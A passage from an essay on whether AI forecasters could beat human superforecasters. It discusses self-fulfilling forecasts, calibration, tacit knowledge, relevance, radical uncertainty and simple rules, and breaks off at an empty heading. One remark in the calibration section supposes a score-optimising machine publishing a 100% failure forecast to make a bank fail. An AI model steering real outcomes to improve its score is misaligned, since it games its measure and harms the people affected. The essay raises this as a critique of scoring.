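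In 1928 Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because people's reactions to a published forecast can make it wrong. In 1954 Grunberg and Modigliani, in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon, in a paper about election polls, answered that a forecaster can sometimes allow for these reactions in advance.

Suppose a pollster publishes a forecast that a party will win a share x of the vote, and some voters respond by moving towards whichever side seems to be losing. The party's actual share turns out to be

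0.6 − 0.2x.

If she publishes 60%, the party gets 48%, and if she publishes 40%, it gets 52%. Both forecasts are wrong because people believed them. But if she publishes 50%, the party gets 50%. She can find this figure by solving x = 0.6 − 0.2x, where x is the share she publishes.

A correct forecast exists in any case like this as long as the reaction is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the published figure never makes the result jump. If the pollster gradually raises her published figure from 0% to 100%, the actual share starts at or above that figure and ends at or below it. Because neither jumps, the two must be equal at some point. Simon, like Grunberg and Modigliani, used a more general theorem from topology, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which also covers forecasts of several quantities at once.

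A forecaster can know that a correct forecast exists without knowing what it is. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that she has to know how people will react to her forecast, including how far they will believe it. If the pollster's voters reacted only half as strongly, so that the result was 0.6 − 0.1x, the correct forecast would be about 54.5%.

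Trial and error doesn't always find the correct forecast. In the original example, suppose the pollster publishes 60% and then keeps replacing her forecast with the result it would have produced. She gets 48%, then 50.4%, then 49.9%, and soon settles on 50%. If voters reacted much more strongly, so that a forecast of x produced a result of 1.1 − 1.2x, the correct forecast would still be 50%. But starting from 60%, she would get 38%, then 64.4%, and move further from 50% each time.

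Real reactions to polls are hard to measure. Voters may move towards the party that is ahead (the bandwagon effect) or the one that is behind (the underdog effect). Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues, in *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions*, note that published studies disagree about how strong both effects are. For markets, Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that in a model economy with uncertainty, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data, even when the economy is otherwise well behaved.

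Palacio-Vera's own model contains two types of people. "Hermits" do the opposite of what they expect most others to do, like drivers who avoid a road they think will be busy. "Trackers" do the same as they expect others to do, like depositors in a bank run. When there are enough hermits, a correct public forecast is possible whenever a correct private one is. When everyone is a tracker, a forecast that the bank will fail can come true if people believe it, and so can a forecast that it will survive. A public forecaster then mainly needs credibility. A superintelligence with a long record of accurate forecasts would have plenty, so its forecast might decide whether the bank survived.

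### The contrarian

Continuity fails when one person sets out to prove the forecaster wrong. If a minister will resign when the published chance of his resigning is below 50%, and stay when it is 50% or more, no published figure can match what he does.

The forecaster can still predict what the contrarian will do. If she publishes 30% and seals a private forecast of 100% in an envelope, the private forecast will be right. The contrarian shows only that some forecasts can't be both public and correct, however intelligent the forecaster is.

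Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, finds that a forecaster can remain calibrated even when forecasts influence what they predict, a problem known as performative prediction. He considers a forecaster who publishes predictions for many similar cases and observes each outcome. At first she doesn't know how people react to her predictions, and their reactions can include sudden jumps. He proves that an efficient learning procedure can still produce forecasts that pass a set of calibration checks chosen in advance.

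A forecaster can look perfectly calibrated even when people always defy her forecasts, but this is worth less than it sounds. Suppose she forecasts whether each of a long series of ministers will resign, and each does the opposite of what she calls more likely. She publishes a 49.9% chance of resignation for half of them, who all resign, and 50.1% for the rest, who all stay. A check that groups the two figures together will find that about half the ministers resigned, which matches her forecasts. But her Brier score is about 0.25, no better than if she had always said 50%.

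Perdomo proves that forecasts can satisfy very demanding calibration requirements and still explain none of the variation in outcomes, and can even have the worst score available. Suppose depositors believe whatever chance of failure a forecaster publishes for their bank, and the bank then fails with exactly that probability. Every forecast is then calibrated. Publishing 50% gives an expected Brier score of 0.25, the worst possible in this case, while publishing either 0% or 100% gives a perfect score of 0. A machine optimised only for its score could therefore publish 100% and cause the bank to fail.

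In that example the forecaster gets a better score by steering the outcome, so a high score is no longer evidence of foresight. Perdomo's procedure also needs a lot of cases. The remaining calibration error shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, so cutting it by a factor of ten takes about a hundred times as many cases. A hospital predicting heart disease might have enough patients for that, but there have been too few presidential elections to do the same for election forecasts.

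### Feedback and the "AI oracle"

In his Lawfare essay, Joel Brenner, a former head of US counterintelligence policy, cites feedback as a reason not to rely on AI in national security. Carrying an umbrella doesn't stop the rain, he writes, but governments and companies react to one another's moves. He concludes that social and political predictions will always be less accurate than weather forecasts. He adds that governments will use rival AI systems against each other, and that surprise would become more likely if the systems within one government all agreed.

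His argument treats two kinds of feedback as one. Governments react to each other whether or not anyone makes a forecast. Those reactions make their behaviour complicated, but a forecaster can study them. Governments react to the forecast only if they hear about it or if someone acts on it. An AI system that secretly warns one government of an attack has no fixed-point problem until that government does something. If the government then reinforces the border and the attacker gives up, the warning will look like a mistake even though it was useful. The system can avoid this by giving separate forecasts, such as a 40% chance of attack if the government does nothing and 10% if it sends troops, though nobody can score the forecast for the option the government doesn't choose.

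The argument is stronger when an opponent is trying to be unpredictable. A general choosing between two river crossings can toss a coin. If he does, nobody can expect a Brier score better than 0.25 before the toss, however much they know about him. But he then has to move troops, fuel and bridging equipment, and a forecaster who spots them will know which crossing he chose.

Brenner also argues that the future is contingent, so the same situation can lead to more than one outcome, and he cites the butterfly effect, a popular name for chaos. Both points support his claim that warnings will remain probabilistic. They don't support any particular limit on accuracy, because even a forecast of 95% is probabilistic.

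### The same limits for people

As Heninger and Johnson point out, anything that limits an arbitrarily intelligent system also limits anything less intelligent. A person can't measure a pinball more precisely than the best possible machine, know tomorrow's discoveries today, or publish a correct forecast about the contrary minister. If these limits are severe, no machine could forecast much better than the best human forecasters, which is a reason to doubt the headroom claim. The limits don't support the human-access claim.

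In 1973 the head of Israel's military intelligence was certain that Egypt wouldn't risk crossing the Suez Canal, despite what Lawfare describes as ample evidence that it intended to, and Egypt then crossed. Brenner uses the case to show that AI can't open closed minds, and leaders can indeed ignore a good forecast. But neither chaos nor feedback hid the attack. A person misjudged the available evidence, and a better forecaster could avoid that kind of error.

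The reaction problem could be worse for a machine. Hardly anyone changes their plans because of an unknown superforecaster's forecasts, so they have little effect on events. Millions of people might act on a famous machine's forecasts, and it would have to predict their reactions as well. This would make its public forecasts harder to get right, though its private ones would be no harder than the superforecaster's.

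AI Impacts suggests that chaos would make a neuron-by-neuron simulation of someone's brain fail within about a second, and that people often predict each other better by putting themselves in the other person's place. This works, it says, because the two brains are built alike. If so, a detailed simulation may be the wrong method. But empathy is subject to the same chaos, and according to AI Impacts it works by producing rules of thumb about how people tend to behave. A machine could try to learn such rules from records of what people have done, and AI Impacts allows that there may be better ones that nobody has found yet.

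## The argument from tacit and bodily knowledge

People who predict others by imagining themselves in their place usually can't say how they do it. Several philosophers have argued that abilities like this are beyond computers, or at least beyond any that people know how to build. They were mostly writing about thought in general, so each argument needs a further step to imply anything about forecasting.

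### Knowing more than we can tell

In *Tacit Knowing*, the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi (1962) begins by claiming that "there are things that we know but cannot tell". A cyclist keeps her balance without being able to say how, and she may even have a wrong theory about it. Polanyi explains that she attends to the road while relying on many small movements without attending to them. If she gave the movements her full attention, she could no longer ride.

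He thinks much of perception works the same way. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had spied for the Soviet Union, hesitated to identify his suspected accomplice from photographs, but recognised him in a film of him walking. Medical students can learn the symptoms of a disease from a textbook, but they can't use that knowledge until they have practised at the bedside. Polanyi also cites an experiment in which people saw nonsense syllables, some followed by an electric shock. They came to expect the shock when they saw those syllables, but named the wrong ones when asked which syllables came before the shock.

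This applies to forecasting only if people also pick up such cues about future events, the cues are reliable, and a machine can't get the same information in some other way. If so, experienced people should forecast better than their stated reasons would allow, and they should lose their advantage when they have only a written summary. Medicine fits this fairly well, since a diagnosis is partly a forecast and doctors see many patients. It is less clear that anyone gets enough practice with coups to develop a feel for them.

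Polanyi's claim is also about what people can say, not what a machine can learn. Tacit knowledge was a serious obstacle when programmers had to write knowledge into a computer as explicit rules, but modern systems learn from examples. Software can learn to recognise faces without being told which features to use, and its developers can't fully explain how it does so. A machine can therefore acquire knowledge that is tacit in Polanyi's sense.

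### A body and a stake in the situation

In *Why Heideggerian AI Failed* (2007), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus recalls that Marvin Minsky, the head of MIT's AI laboratory, expected a few million stored facts to give a computer common sense. Dreyfus thought the real difficulty was knowing which facts matter in a given situation. One version of this is the frame problem, in which a program must work out which of its stored facts might now be out of date when something in the world changes. Minsky suggested grouping facts by typical situation, such as a birthday party. But then the program has to recognise that it is at a birthday party, which takes more facts and another way of selecting them, and so on without end.

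Dreyfus argues that people avoid this problem because experience has taught them to respond directly to what matters. When a classroom gets too warm, a teacher notices the windows and keeps ignoring the chalk dust in the corners. What she notices depends on her body, her needs and the culture she grew up in.

Dreyfus also gives an example about forecasting. Someone betting on a horse race usually considers the horse's age and past performance, the jockey, and the competition. But the race may depend on something odder, such as the horse's allergy to goldenrod or a recent quarrel between the jockey and the owner. No list of relevant facts could include everything of this kind, yet Dreyfus says experienced bettors see that such a fact matters when they come across it.

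If this ability depends on having a human body and human concerns, machines should do well when someone has fixed the relevant facts in advance and badly when the decisive fact is unusual. But the example doesn't show that the bettor needs a stake of her own. She needs to know that quarrels upset jockeys, which she could learn from having been upset by quarrels herself or from reading about many other people's. Having a stake can also make forecasts worse. A canvasser who badly wants her party to win may notice more on the doorstep than a neutral observer, but she may also mistake politeness for support.

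The usual reply to Dreyfus is that his main target was AI built on explicit symbols and rules. In *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*, Dreyfus and Dreyfus themselves contrast that approach with the attempt to model the brain. Today's language models descend from the latter. They contain no list of facts marked as relevant to horse races, but a model told that the jockey has fought with the owner can probably infer that this hurts the horse's chances.

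This reply answers the horse-race example, but not everyone thinks it solves the frame problem. *Machines of Meaning* (2024) argues that language models face a new version of the problem, because they depend on their original training data and can't keep learning as language and its uses change. An AI forecaster partly gets around this by looking up current news, such as a report of yesterday's quarrel, but it will interpret the report using habits it learned in training.

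Dreyfus leaves open the possibility that computers could do what people do. He accepts that a computer can run the neuroscientist Walter Freeman's model of how a rabbit's brain learns which smells matter. But he argues that a machine would need a detailed model of a human body, with our desires, pains and cultural background, before things could matter to it as they matter to us, and he thinks there is no chance of anyone building one. Even if he is right, a machine may be able to predict what will matter to a jockey without anything mattering to it.

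### Picking out what is relevant

Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024), in *Naturalizing relevance realization*, make a stronger claim. Their theory builds on earlier work by one of them, the cognitive scientist John Vervaeke. They say that every living thing, including a bacterium, can pick out what is relevant to it, and that no algorithm can. An algorithm works in what they call a small world, where someone has already defined the problem and the possible moves. Living things have to cope with a large world, where nobody has done this for them. The argument runs roughly as follows:

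1. Before anyone can solve a problem by following rules, someone has to decide what the problem is and what bears on it.
2. In a large world, nobody can list in advance everything that might bear on a problem, and the relevant things have no single property in common.
3. An algorithm that searched for the relevant things would need to know where to search. Finding that out is another problem of the same kind, which leads to an infinite regress.
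4. Living things do manage to pick out what is relevant, so they must be doing something that isn't an algorithm.

They add that things can be relevant only to something with goals of its own, and that such goals come from having to keep oneself alive. Machines get their goals from people.

The last step of the argument is doubtful, because the regress has to stop somewhere in living things too. A bacterium starts with receptors for certain chemicals, which it has because they helped its ancestors survive, so it doesn't search through everything in the water for what might matter. Similarly, a language model starts with tendencies that helped it succeed in training. Both starting points leave out things that later turn out to matter.

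Machines could still forecast well even if the argument is sound. Jaeger and colleagues accept that an algorithm can imitate the process of finding what is relevant, though never completely. A forecaster's Brier score depends only on the probabilities she states and on what happens. A machine that reaches the same probability as a person through imitation will therefore get the same score, whether or not anything is truly relevant to it.

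In addition, whoever writes a forecast question has already done much of the work. A person who asks whether a minister will resign by 30 June has chosen the event, the deadline and the possible answers. The forecaster still has to decide whether to read about the minister's health, his party's finances or his brother's business. On this view, AI forecasters should do well when people have written the question and pointed to the sources, and much worse when they have to decide for themselves what to look at.

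A recent experiment bears on part of this prediction, though it didn't involve forecasting. *Realize What Matters* (Theologitis, Light and colleagues, 2026) used the theory of relevance realization to design a better way for language models to work with large collections of documents. The system summarises each document with the task in mind, then summarises it again in light of the other documents. It uses these summaries to decide how to organise the information, for example as a table or a graph, and then works out the answer.

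One example is the question of how many people Dracula kills on his voyage to England and during his stay there. Bram Stoker's novel consists of letters, diaries and newspaper cuttings. One cutting reports an unidentified corpse tied to a ship's helm. Its importance becomes clear only to someone who has also read the ship's log, where the captain plans to tie his hands to the wheel. The new system found all 13 victims, while nine rival systems failed to account for the deaths on the ship. On two standard tests of reasoning over many documents, the new system beat the best rival by about 20 and 8 percentage points.

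So an ordinary program can revise what it treats as relevant as it reads, and this can make its forecasts considerably more accurate. Jaeger and colleagues could fairly answer that people still chose the question and collected the documents. But human forecasters usually get their questions from someone else too, so this gives them no advantage over the machine in a forecasting contest.

Jaeger and colleagues also argue that nobody can list the possible futures in advance, because living things create new possibilities as they act. If so, nobody can assign a probability to each one, but this is as much a problem for people as for machines. It is also less serious than it may seem, because a forecaster asked whether someone will resign by a deadline has only two outcomes to consider.

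### Gödel and the human mind

In 1961 the philosopher J. R. Lucas used mathematics to argue that no computer could reproduce human thought, and the physicist Roger Penrose later did the same. Kurt Gödel had proved in 1931 that any consistent system of formal rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statement unprovable. Lucas and Penrose argued that a human mathematician can see that this statement is true, so her mind can't be working by those rules. The best-known objection is that she can see it only if she knows the rules are consistent. If the rules were complicated enough to describe a human brain, she might have no way of knowing that.

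Jaeger and colleagues also cite Gödel, but only as an analogy. They ask why we should expect to formalise the living world if we can't completely formalise even mathematics.

For this argument to apply to forecasting, seeing the truth of such statements would also have to help people estimate the chance of a war, and there is no obvious reason why it should. If people did have a non-computable ability that helped them forecast, some of their lead over machines should remain however much data and computing power the machines had. This would be hard to confirm, because a lead that has lasted so far may only mean that the machines aren't good enough yet.

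### Four versions of the claim

These arguments support the idea that people have something machines lack, but they differ on what it is. The differences matter because a machine could overcome some of these supposed limits by using cameras and microphones and questioning people.

| What people have | Could a machine with sensors and human informants get around it? | What we should observe |
|---|---|---|
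| Different inputs, such as sights, sounds and things people tell them in confidence | Mostly | People lose their lead when the machine gets the same inputs |
| A different way of processing the same inputs | Only if it learns from enough examples or uses people's judgements | People keep their lead with equal inputs, but it shrinks as the machine trains |
| A mental process that no computer can carry out | Only by using people's judgements | Some of the lead remains, whatever the machine's training |
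| Knowledge that comes from taking part | Partly | People who take part forecast better than people who watch a recording |

Fuchs seems to have had difficulty with the photographs partly because, unlike the film, they didn't show how the man moved. A camera can record movement as well as a person can see it, and sensors can detect things that people can't. In another experiment that Polanyi describes, people learned to silence an unpleasant noise with a muscle twitch too small for them to feel. The experimenters could measure the twitch by amplifying the muscle's electrical signal a million times.

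Better sensors don't help if the difference is in how people process what they see. A machine could have a perfect recording of a minister's face and still not recognise that he is about to resign. It could learn this from thousands of recordings of ministers, labelled by whether they resigned, but no such collection exists. It would do better to learn about faces in general and then apply that to ministers, as people presumably do.

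Dreyfus's view fits best with the idea that people learn by taking part. A mediator in peace talks finds out how badly one side wants a deal by making an offer and seeing how it reacts. Someone who watches a recording can see the reaction but can't try a different offer. An AI system could take part in talks, but the delegates might treat it differently from a person, so what it learned might be poor evidence of how they will treat each other.

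Most of this knowledge is unavailable to superforecasters too. They mostly work from public information about events in many countries, and usually haven't met the ministers or watched the talks. Their success therefore doesn't depend on being present at events. If they have an advantage over machines, it is more likely to come from a lifetime of dealing with people in general.

### What written records preserve

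Much of what people know tacitly leaves traces in writing. A doctor may be unable to say how she recognised a disease, but her diagnosis goes into the patient's records, along with the test results and what happened afterwards. A machine can learn from thousands of these records which patients doctors worry about and whether they are right to. Similarly, when a bettor sees a jockey looking miserable and bets against him, her bet affects the odds, which a machine can read, even if she never explains her reasons.

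These traces are incomplete. The odds combine many people's opinions and don't show that one person saw the jockey's face. If she didn't bet, the odds don't reflect what she saw.

People also rarely write down what everyone already knows. Few people have ever needed to say, as Dreyfus does, that writing "open windows" on the blackboard has no effect on the windows. A language model can probably infer this from the many stories in which people get up and open a window. It will have more trouble with a local habit that is obvious to everyone in one town but that no outsider has ever described.

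### Turning a hunch into a number

The machine could also ask people for their conclusions, which are all a forecaster needs, even when the reasons behind them are tacit. Polanyi's cyclist can say whether she is about to fall, though she can't describe the movements she relies on, and the doctor can name the disease without being able to say exactly how she recognised it.

Return to the canvasser, and suppose that a machine with all the polls gives her party a 70% chance of winning. She reports that the mood on the doorsteps is good, but can't say why she thinks so. In past elections, canvassers like her reported a good mood before 60% of wins and 40% of losses. If her impression is independent of the polls, apart from what both reveal about the result, the machine should multiply the odds of winning by 0.6/0.4:

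(0.7/0.3) × (0.6/0.4) = 3.5.

Odds of 3.5 to 1 are a probability of about 78%. If she had reported a bad mood, the same method would have given 61%. The machine's expected Brier score is 0.21 without her report and about 0.203 with it. If canvassers reported a good mood before 90% of wins and 10% of losses, the expected score with her report would be about 0.084. In both cases, the machine needs to know how often people like her have been right, but it doesn't need to understand doorsteps. Whether gut feelings are as reliable as the 90% and 10% figures assume is a question for experiments.

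The machine also has to avoid counting the same evidence twice. If the canvasser has seen the polls, her good mood may come from them rather than from the voters she talked to. The machine could ask for her impression before showing her any polls, or compare her reports with those of canvassers in other towns. If she has no impression but feels obliged to give a number, her answer will only add noise.

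If this works, tacit knowledge doesn't keep machines from forecasting well, although the machine still needs the canvasser's help to get it.

### When nobody asks

The machine can use a hunch only if somebody asks for it. A stable hand who saw the jockey arguing with the owner may not mention it because he doesn't know anyone is forecasting the race. The machine may not ask because it has no evidence of a quarrel. A person who happened to be in the stable would have heard the argument.

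A machine could reduce this problem by asking everybody whether anything unusual has happened. It could ask far more people than a human forecaster could, but many of the answers would be useless, and the people with the most interesting news may have reasons to keep quiet. It would also need to be good at asking. In *$1 Trillion into AI, and It Still Can’t Ask the Right Questions*, the superforecaster Ryan Adler (2025) describes trying to get leading models to write solid forecasting questions and being unimpressed. Models have improved since then, and writing a precise contest question is a different skill from noticing that a stable hand has something to say.

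Asking someone about a hunch is harder still when it arises only in action. A mediator may sense halfway through a sentence that one side is about to walk out, and change her offer before she has put the feeling into words. Nobody could have asked her about it a minute earlier. If someone interrupted to ask, she would have to stop attending to the delegates, and by Polanyi's account she might lose the feeling.

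This matters a great deal for running the talks, but less for most forecasts. If the mediator reports her impression that evening, the machine still has plenty of time to use it in forecasting whether the two sides will sign an agreement within three months. But only someone in the room can usefully predict whether they will walk out in the next five minutes. Tacit knowledge should therefore give people their largest advantage over very short horizons, whereas a superintelligence would need to improve most on superforecasters over long ones. It could still matter over longer horizons if the mediator picks up something lasting, such as a delegate's real unwillingness to compromise, and never thinks to report it.

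### A forecaster who changed his mind

In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), the superforecaster Robert de Neufville still thinks that language models lack the tacit sense of how things tend to go that people get from living, but he now thinks this matters less than he once thought. In *Language Models Still Can't Forecast* (July 2025), he doubted that models could produce insights near the frontier of human knowledge. He dropped that objection after they began to solve important open problems in mathematics.

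He now believes that human forecasters often use judgement because proper analysis would take them too long. A machine doesn't need the shortcut, since it can look up how often similar events have happened for almost every part of a question. He estimates that a model can do in half an hour what would take him a week. An AI forecaster from Preseen, a company he works with, read Amharic election results in Ethiopian government documents for one question and followed Vatican newsletters for another.

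His connection with Preseen gives him a reason to be optimistic, but his argument makes sense regardless. If he guesses that a government will survive because he has no time to look up 200 similar governments, a machine that does look them up doesn't need his guess. But looking things up doesn't help when his judgement rests on something nobody has recorded. His examples rely on election results and the Pope's travel plans, which were already in writing, so a machine could look them up. He also says that AI forecasters sometimes miss connections that other forecasters would make, as Dreyfus would have expected, but adds that people do this too.

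Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*, a 2026 response to claims that AI has caught up with superforecasters, objects that some of the evidence comes from questions with plenty of data, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, for which forecasters can use temperature records. Good Judgment says its clients more often ask about new geopolitical situations with little data. It sells human forecasts, so it too has an interest in the matter. But if de Neufville is right that analysis can replace judgement where records are good, judgement should matter most on the questions Good Judgment describes.

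## The argument from events without precedent

If judgement matters most where records are poor, it should matter most of all for events unlike anything that has happened before. Several economists and psychologists have made arguments of this kind, which run roughly as follows:

1. A machine forecasts by finding patterns in records of the past.
2. Some important events differ in kind from anything in those records.
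3. So a machine can't forecast these events well, however many records it has.
4. People cope with such events by other means, such as simple rules, stories or theories about causes.

The last step makes this argument a version of the human-access claim. Without that step, the argument would only be a reason to doubt the headroom claim, since people have no records of the future either.

### Risk and uncertainty

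Knight (1921) distinguished risk from uncertainty in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*. With risk, we know how often each outcome occurs in a group of similar cases, either by calculation, as with dice, or from past statistics. With uncertainty, we don't know this, usually because the situation is "in a high degree unique" (Knight, quoted in Burgin).

Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 shops, each with a 2% chance per year of a fire costing £100,000. It can expect about 20 fires a year, so it charges each shop £2,000 plus a share of its expenses, and the shopkeeper treats fire as a fixed cost, like rent. In his chapter on the *Meaning of Risk and Uncertainty*, Knight reasons that a cost like this can't be a source of profit, and that profit has to come from judging something nobody could insure against, such as whether a town in 1905 would pay to watch moving pictures.

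In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), the statistician Leonard Savage drew a related distinction between small and large worlds, which Jaeger and colleagues later applied to living things. Under Savage's theory, a person assigns a probability to every possible state of the world and then chooses the action with the best expected result. He thought that nobody could plan even a picnic this way, and that the method made sense only in a small world, such as a lottery, where someone can list all the states and consequences in advance.

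In *Radical Uncertainty* (2020), the economists John Kay and Mervyn King argue that people often shouldn't put probabilities on unique events, because doing so implies knowledge that nobody has. In 2011, President Obama's advisers put the chance that the man in a compound in Pakistan was Osama bin Laden at anywhere from about 40% to 95%. Obama said it was fifty-fifty. Kay and King think he meant that he didn't know and had to decide anyway. They advise decision-makers to ask what is going on, build a coherent account of it, and choose plans that will still work if the account is wrong.

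The economist Ludwig von Mises went further, according to Mises Wire. He thought that people who give odds of 9 to 1 on a unique event are only borrowing the language of lottery tickets, and that the odds contain no substantial information about what will happen. Knight was similarly scornful of people who apply Lord Kelvin's praise of measurement to social science. He said that in practice they take it to mean "if you cannot measure, measure anyhow!"

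### What tournaments show about unique events

But people do forecast unique events, and we can measure how well they do it. The Good Judgment Project asked about hundreds of one-time events like Berlusconi leaving office in 2011. Year after year, its best forecasters did far better than someone who always says 50%, which they couldn't have done if their probabilities had meant nothing.

This is possible because a calibration check groups forecasts by their stated probability, not by the kind of event. The coups, treaties and elections that a forecaster calls 70% likely may have nothing else in common, but if about 70% of them happen, we have some reason to trust her next 70% forecast. If the CIA had kept scores for each adviser, Obama would have had a reason to trust some advisers' estimates more than others'.

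Knight came close to this view himself. In the text on Econlib, he says that someone facing a single decision estimates how far to trust her own opinion, expresses that trust as a ratio of successes to trials, and then treats it like any other probability. He says the difference between risk and uncertainty doesn't affect what she does in that one decision.

An event that has no precedent under one description can also have many under another. Britain was the first member state to vote to leave the European Union, but there had been many referendums with close polls, and a forecaster could look up how wrong those polls usually were. A machine that had read about every referendum would be better able to do this than a person who remembered a few.

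We still can't learn much about some surprises from tournaments. A tournament can test whether people foresee a coup they were asked about, but not whether they would have thought of it themselves.

Scores also barely register errors in the probabilities of rare events. Suppose a forecaster gives a 0.1% chance to each of 100 independent events that have never happened before, and the right figure is 2%. Her error, a factor of 20, adds only (0.02 − 0.001)², or about 0.0004, to her expected Brier score. And there is a 13% chance that none of the events happens, in which case she will score better than a forecaster who gave the right figure. So tournaments refute the claim that probabilities for unique events are meaningless, but they are weak evidence that anyone can foresee the rare shocks that worry Kay and King.

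### Stable worlds and simple rules

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer thinks people often cope with unstable situations by ignoring most of the data. He and his colleagues defend the "unstable-world principle" in *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence* (Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues, 2022). It holds that complex algorithms work well in stable situations, such as chess, Go and face recognition, while simple rules tend to do better when the future may differ unpredictably from the past.

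The reason is a trade-off in statistics. Imagine fitting the same model to many different samples of past data. Its expected squared error is

bias² + variance + unavoidable noise.

Bias here is the gap between the model's average prediction and the true average, and variance is how much its predictions change from sample to sample. Adding more adjustable parts to a model usually reduces bias but increases variance, because the model fits chance patterns in the data. A rule with nothing to adjust has no variance, so it can predict more accurately than an adjustable model even if it has more bias.

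Katsikopoulos and colleagues cite several cases where this seems to happen. Managers at an airline assumed that customers would buy again if they had bought something in the past nine months. This rule was wrong for 23% of customers, compared with 27% for a standard statistical model. A 1998 review found that economists beat simple rules at predicting stable quantities, such as government spending, but lost to them on volatile ones, such as interest rates.

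Their main example is Google Flu Trends, which used Google searches to estimate the share of US doctor visits due to flu. Its engineers chose 45 variables from 50 million search queries and fitted them to data from 2003 to 2007. In 2009 the service failed to predict the swine flu outbreak and underestimated flu that summer, because its data came from years in which flu came in winter. Google increased the number of variables to about 160, and the new version overestimated flu in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011 to September 2013. One possible cause is that news coverage led people to search for flu. Google shut the service down in 2015.

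Katsikopoulos and colleagues compared Google Flu Trends with the rule that the share of visits that are for flu this week will equal the latest figure from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency. From March 2007 to August 2015, the rule was off by an average of 0.20 percentage points and Google Flu Trends by 0.38. Because the CDC later revises its figures, the researchers also ran the comparison with the figures it first published, for the weeks where they had them. The average error was then 0.27 points for the rule and 0.42 for Google Flu Trends.

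The rule clearly did better, but simplicity may not be the reason. It used last week's official count, which is excellent evidence about this week. Google's original model didn't use that count. A regression with two adjustable numbers, based on the same count, did about as well as the rule. On the first-published figures it did slightly better, with an average error of 0.24. Another very simple rule, which copied the figure from a year earlier, was off by 0.73.

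Castle (2021), in *Commentary on “Transparent modelling of influenza incidence”*, argues that the rule of copying last week's figure won because it adapts quickly. Comparing it with a similarly simple model shows why this matters. Suppose flu's share of visits varies randomly around 2%, with a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points. A model that always predicts 2% has an expected squared error of 0.09. Copying last week's figure gives 0.18, because it adds last week's random variation to this week's. If a new virus then raises the average to 3%, the fixed model's expected squared error rises to 1.09 and stays there until someone changes the model. The copying rule's error rises to 1.18 for one week and then returns to 0.18.

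Castle also points out that the copying rule fails when an epidemic is growing exponentially. If cases double every week, it always predicts half the true number. Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues (2022) responded to their critics with a second rule, which assumes that the latest change will repeat itself. In the same epidemic it would predict three quarters of the true number, which is still too low. Complex methods can also adapt. Castle's example is a system that combined a neural network with a traditional smoothing method and won a forecasting competition covering 100,000 data series.

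None of this gives people an advantage over machines, since a computer can copy last week's figure as easily as a person can. It could also run both rules alongside a complex model and rely on whichever had the smallest recent errors. It is harder to notice a change in the world before it causes forecasting errors, for example by reading about a new virus in Mexico. The influenza study didn't test whether people do this better than machines.

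### Beliefs that go against the evidence

Felin and Holweg (2024) argue in *Theory Is All You Need* that AI is backward-looking, because its outputs reflect statistical patterns in what people have already written. They argue that people can believe something that the evidence seems to contradict, work out what would make it true, and run experiments that produce new evidence. Felin and Holweg call this mismatch between belief and evidence a data-belief asymmetry.

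The argument's main example is powered flight. In 1888 the scientist Joseph LeConte pointed out that no bird heavier than 50 pounds can fly, and concluded that people never would. Otto Lilienthal, a German aviation pioneer, died in a flight attempt in 1896. Samuel Langley's aircraft failed in front of a large audience nine weeks before the Wright brothers succeeded in 1903. That year the *New York Times* estimated that a flying machine would take between one and ten million years to develop.

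The Wright brothers had a theory that flight required solving the problems of lift, propulsion and steering. LeConte had looked at how much birds weigh, but the brothers studied how birds position their wings when they turn. To solve lift, they built a wind tunnel, tested wings of different shapes, and found that some of Lilienthal's figures were too high. Felin and Holweg conclude that no rational person who followed the existing evidence would have believed in powered flight, and that the brothers were right not to follow it.

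Felin and Holweg admit that they chose this example "opportunistically", and that it is hard to tell in advance whether a belief is delusional or just ahead of its time. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use their theory to forecast. Suppose one in 200 inventions that experts consider impossible turns out to work. Someone who gives each a 0.5% chance of working has an expected Brier score of about 0.005 (lower is better), while someone who is certain that all 200 will work scores 0.995. Historians write about the one that worked, so to show that contrarian beliefs lead to better forecasts, Felin and Holweg would also have to count the failures, such as perpetual-motion machines, and show that people can pick out the winners in advance.

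The Wright brothers did use evidence. By Felin and Holweg's own account, they collected records of earlier attempts from the Smithsonian and kept careful track of their own measurements. LeConte's mistake was to rely on poor evidence, the weight of birds. A forecaster who had seen the brothers' test results in the summer of 1903 would have given them a much better chance than the *New York Times* did. Few people could have seen those results, because the brothers had chosen Kitty Hawk partly for its privacy, but a machine could have used them if the brothers had shared them.

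### Making something happen

It can be rational to try something that will probably fail. If an invention would be worth £100,000 and an attempt costs £2,000, a 5% chance of success justifies the attempt, because the expected return is £5,000. Felin and Holweg measure how strongly people believe something by how likely they are to act on it, but people also act because the prize is large. So the Wright brothers could rationally try to build an aeroplane without being more confident than the evidence allowed.

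A person can help bring about an unprecedented event and still forecast it badly. In a 1908 speech, Wilbur Wright recalled telling his brother in 1901 that men would not fly for fifty years. The brothers flew two years later.

Inventors may need some overconfidence to keep going after repeated failures. If so, it helps their motivation but would make their forecasts worse. A machine could be designed to keep trying while still reporting that it will probably fail.

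The introduction to a special issue of the journal *Strategy Science*, also called *Can AI Do Strategy?*, makes a useful distinction between four kinds of question:

- What will happen if things continue as they are?
- What will happen if I do something familiar?
- What would happen if I did something that has worked elsewhere but that I have never tried?
- What would have to be true for something entirely new to become possible?

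Most questions in forecasting contests are of the first kind, while the Wright brothers were working on one of the last kind. Felin and Holweg would probably accept this, because they think prediction is the wrong goal for the most important business decisions. Their argument is therefore mainly about who should run a company or a laboratory, but it bears on forecasting when the outcome depends on whether a new theory is correct. Estimating the chance of powered flight by 1910 required judging whether the Wright brothers understood lift, and a machine that couldn't reason about causes would have done this badly.

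### Can machines propose and test theories?

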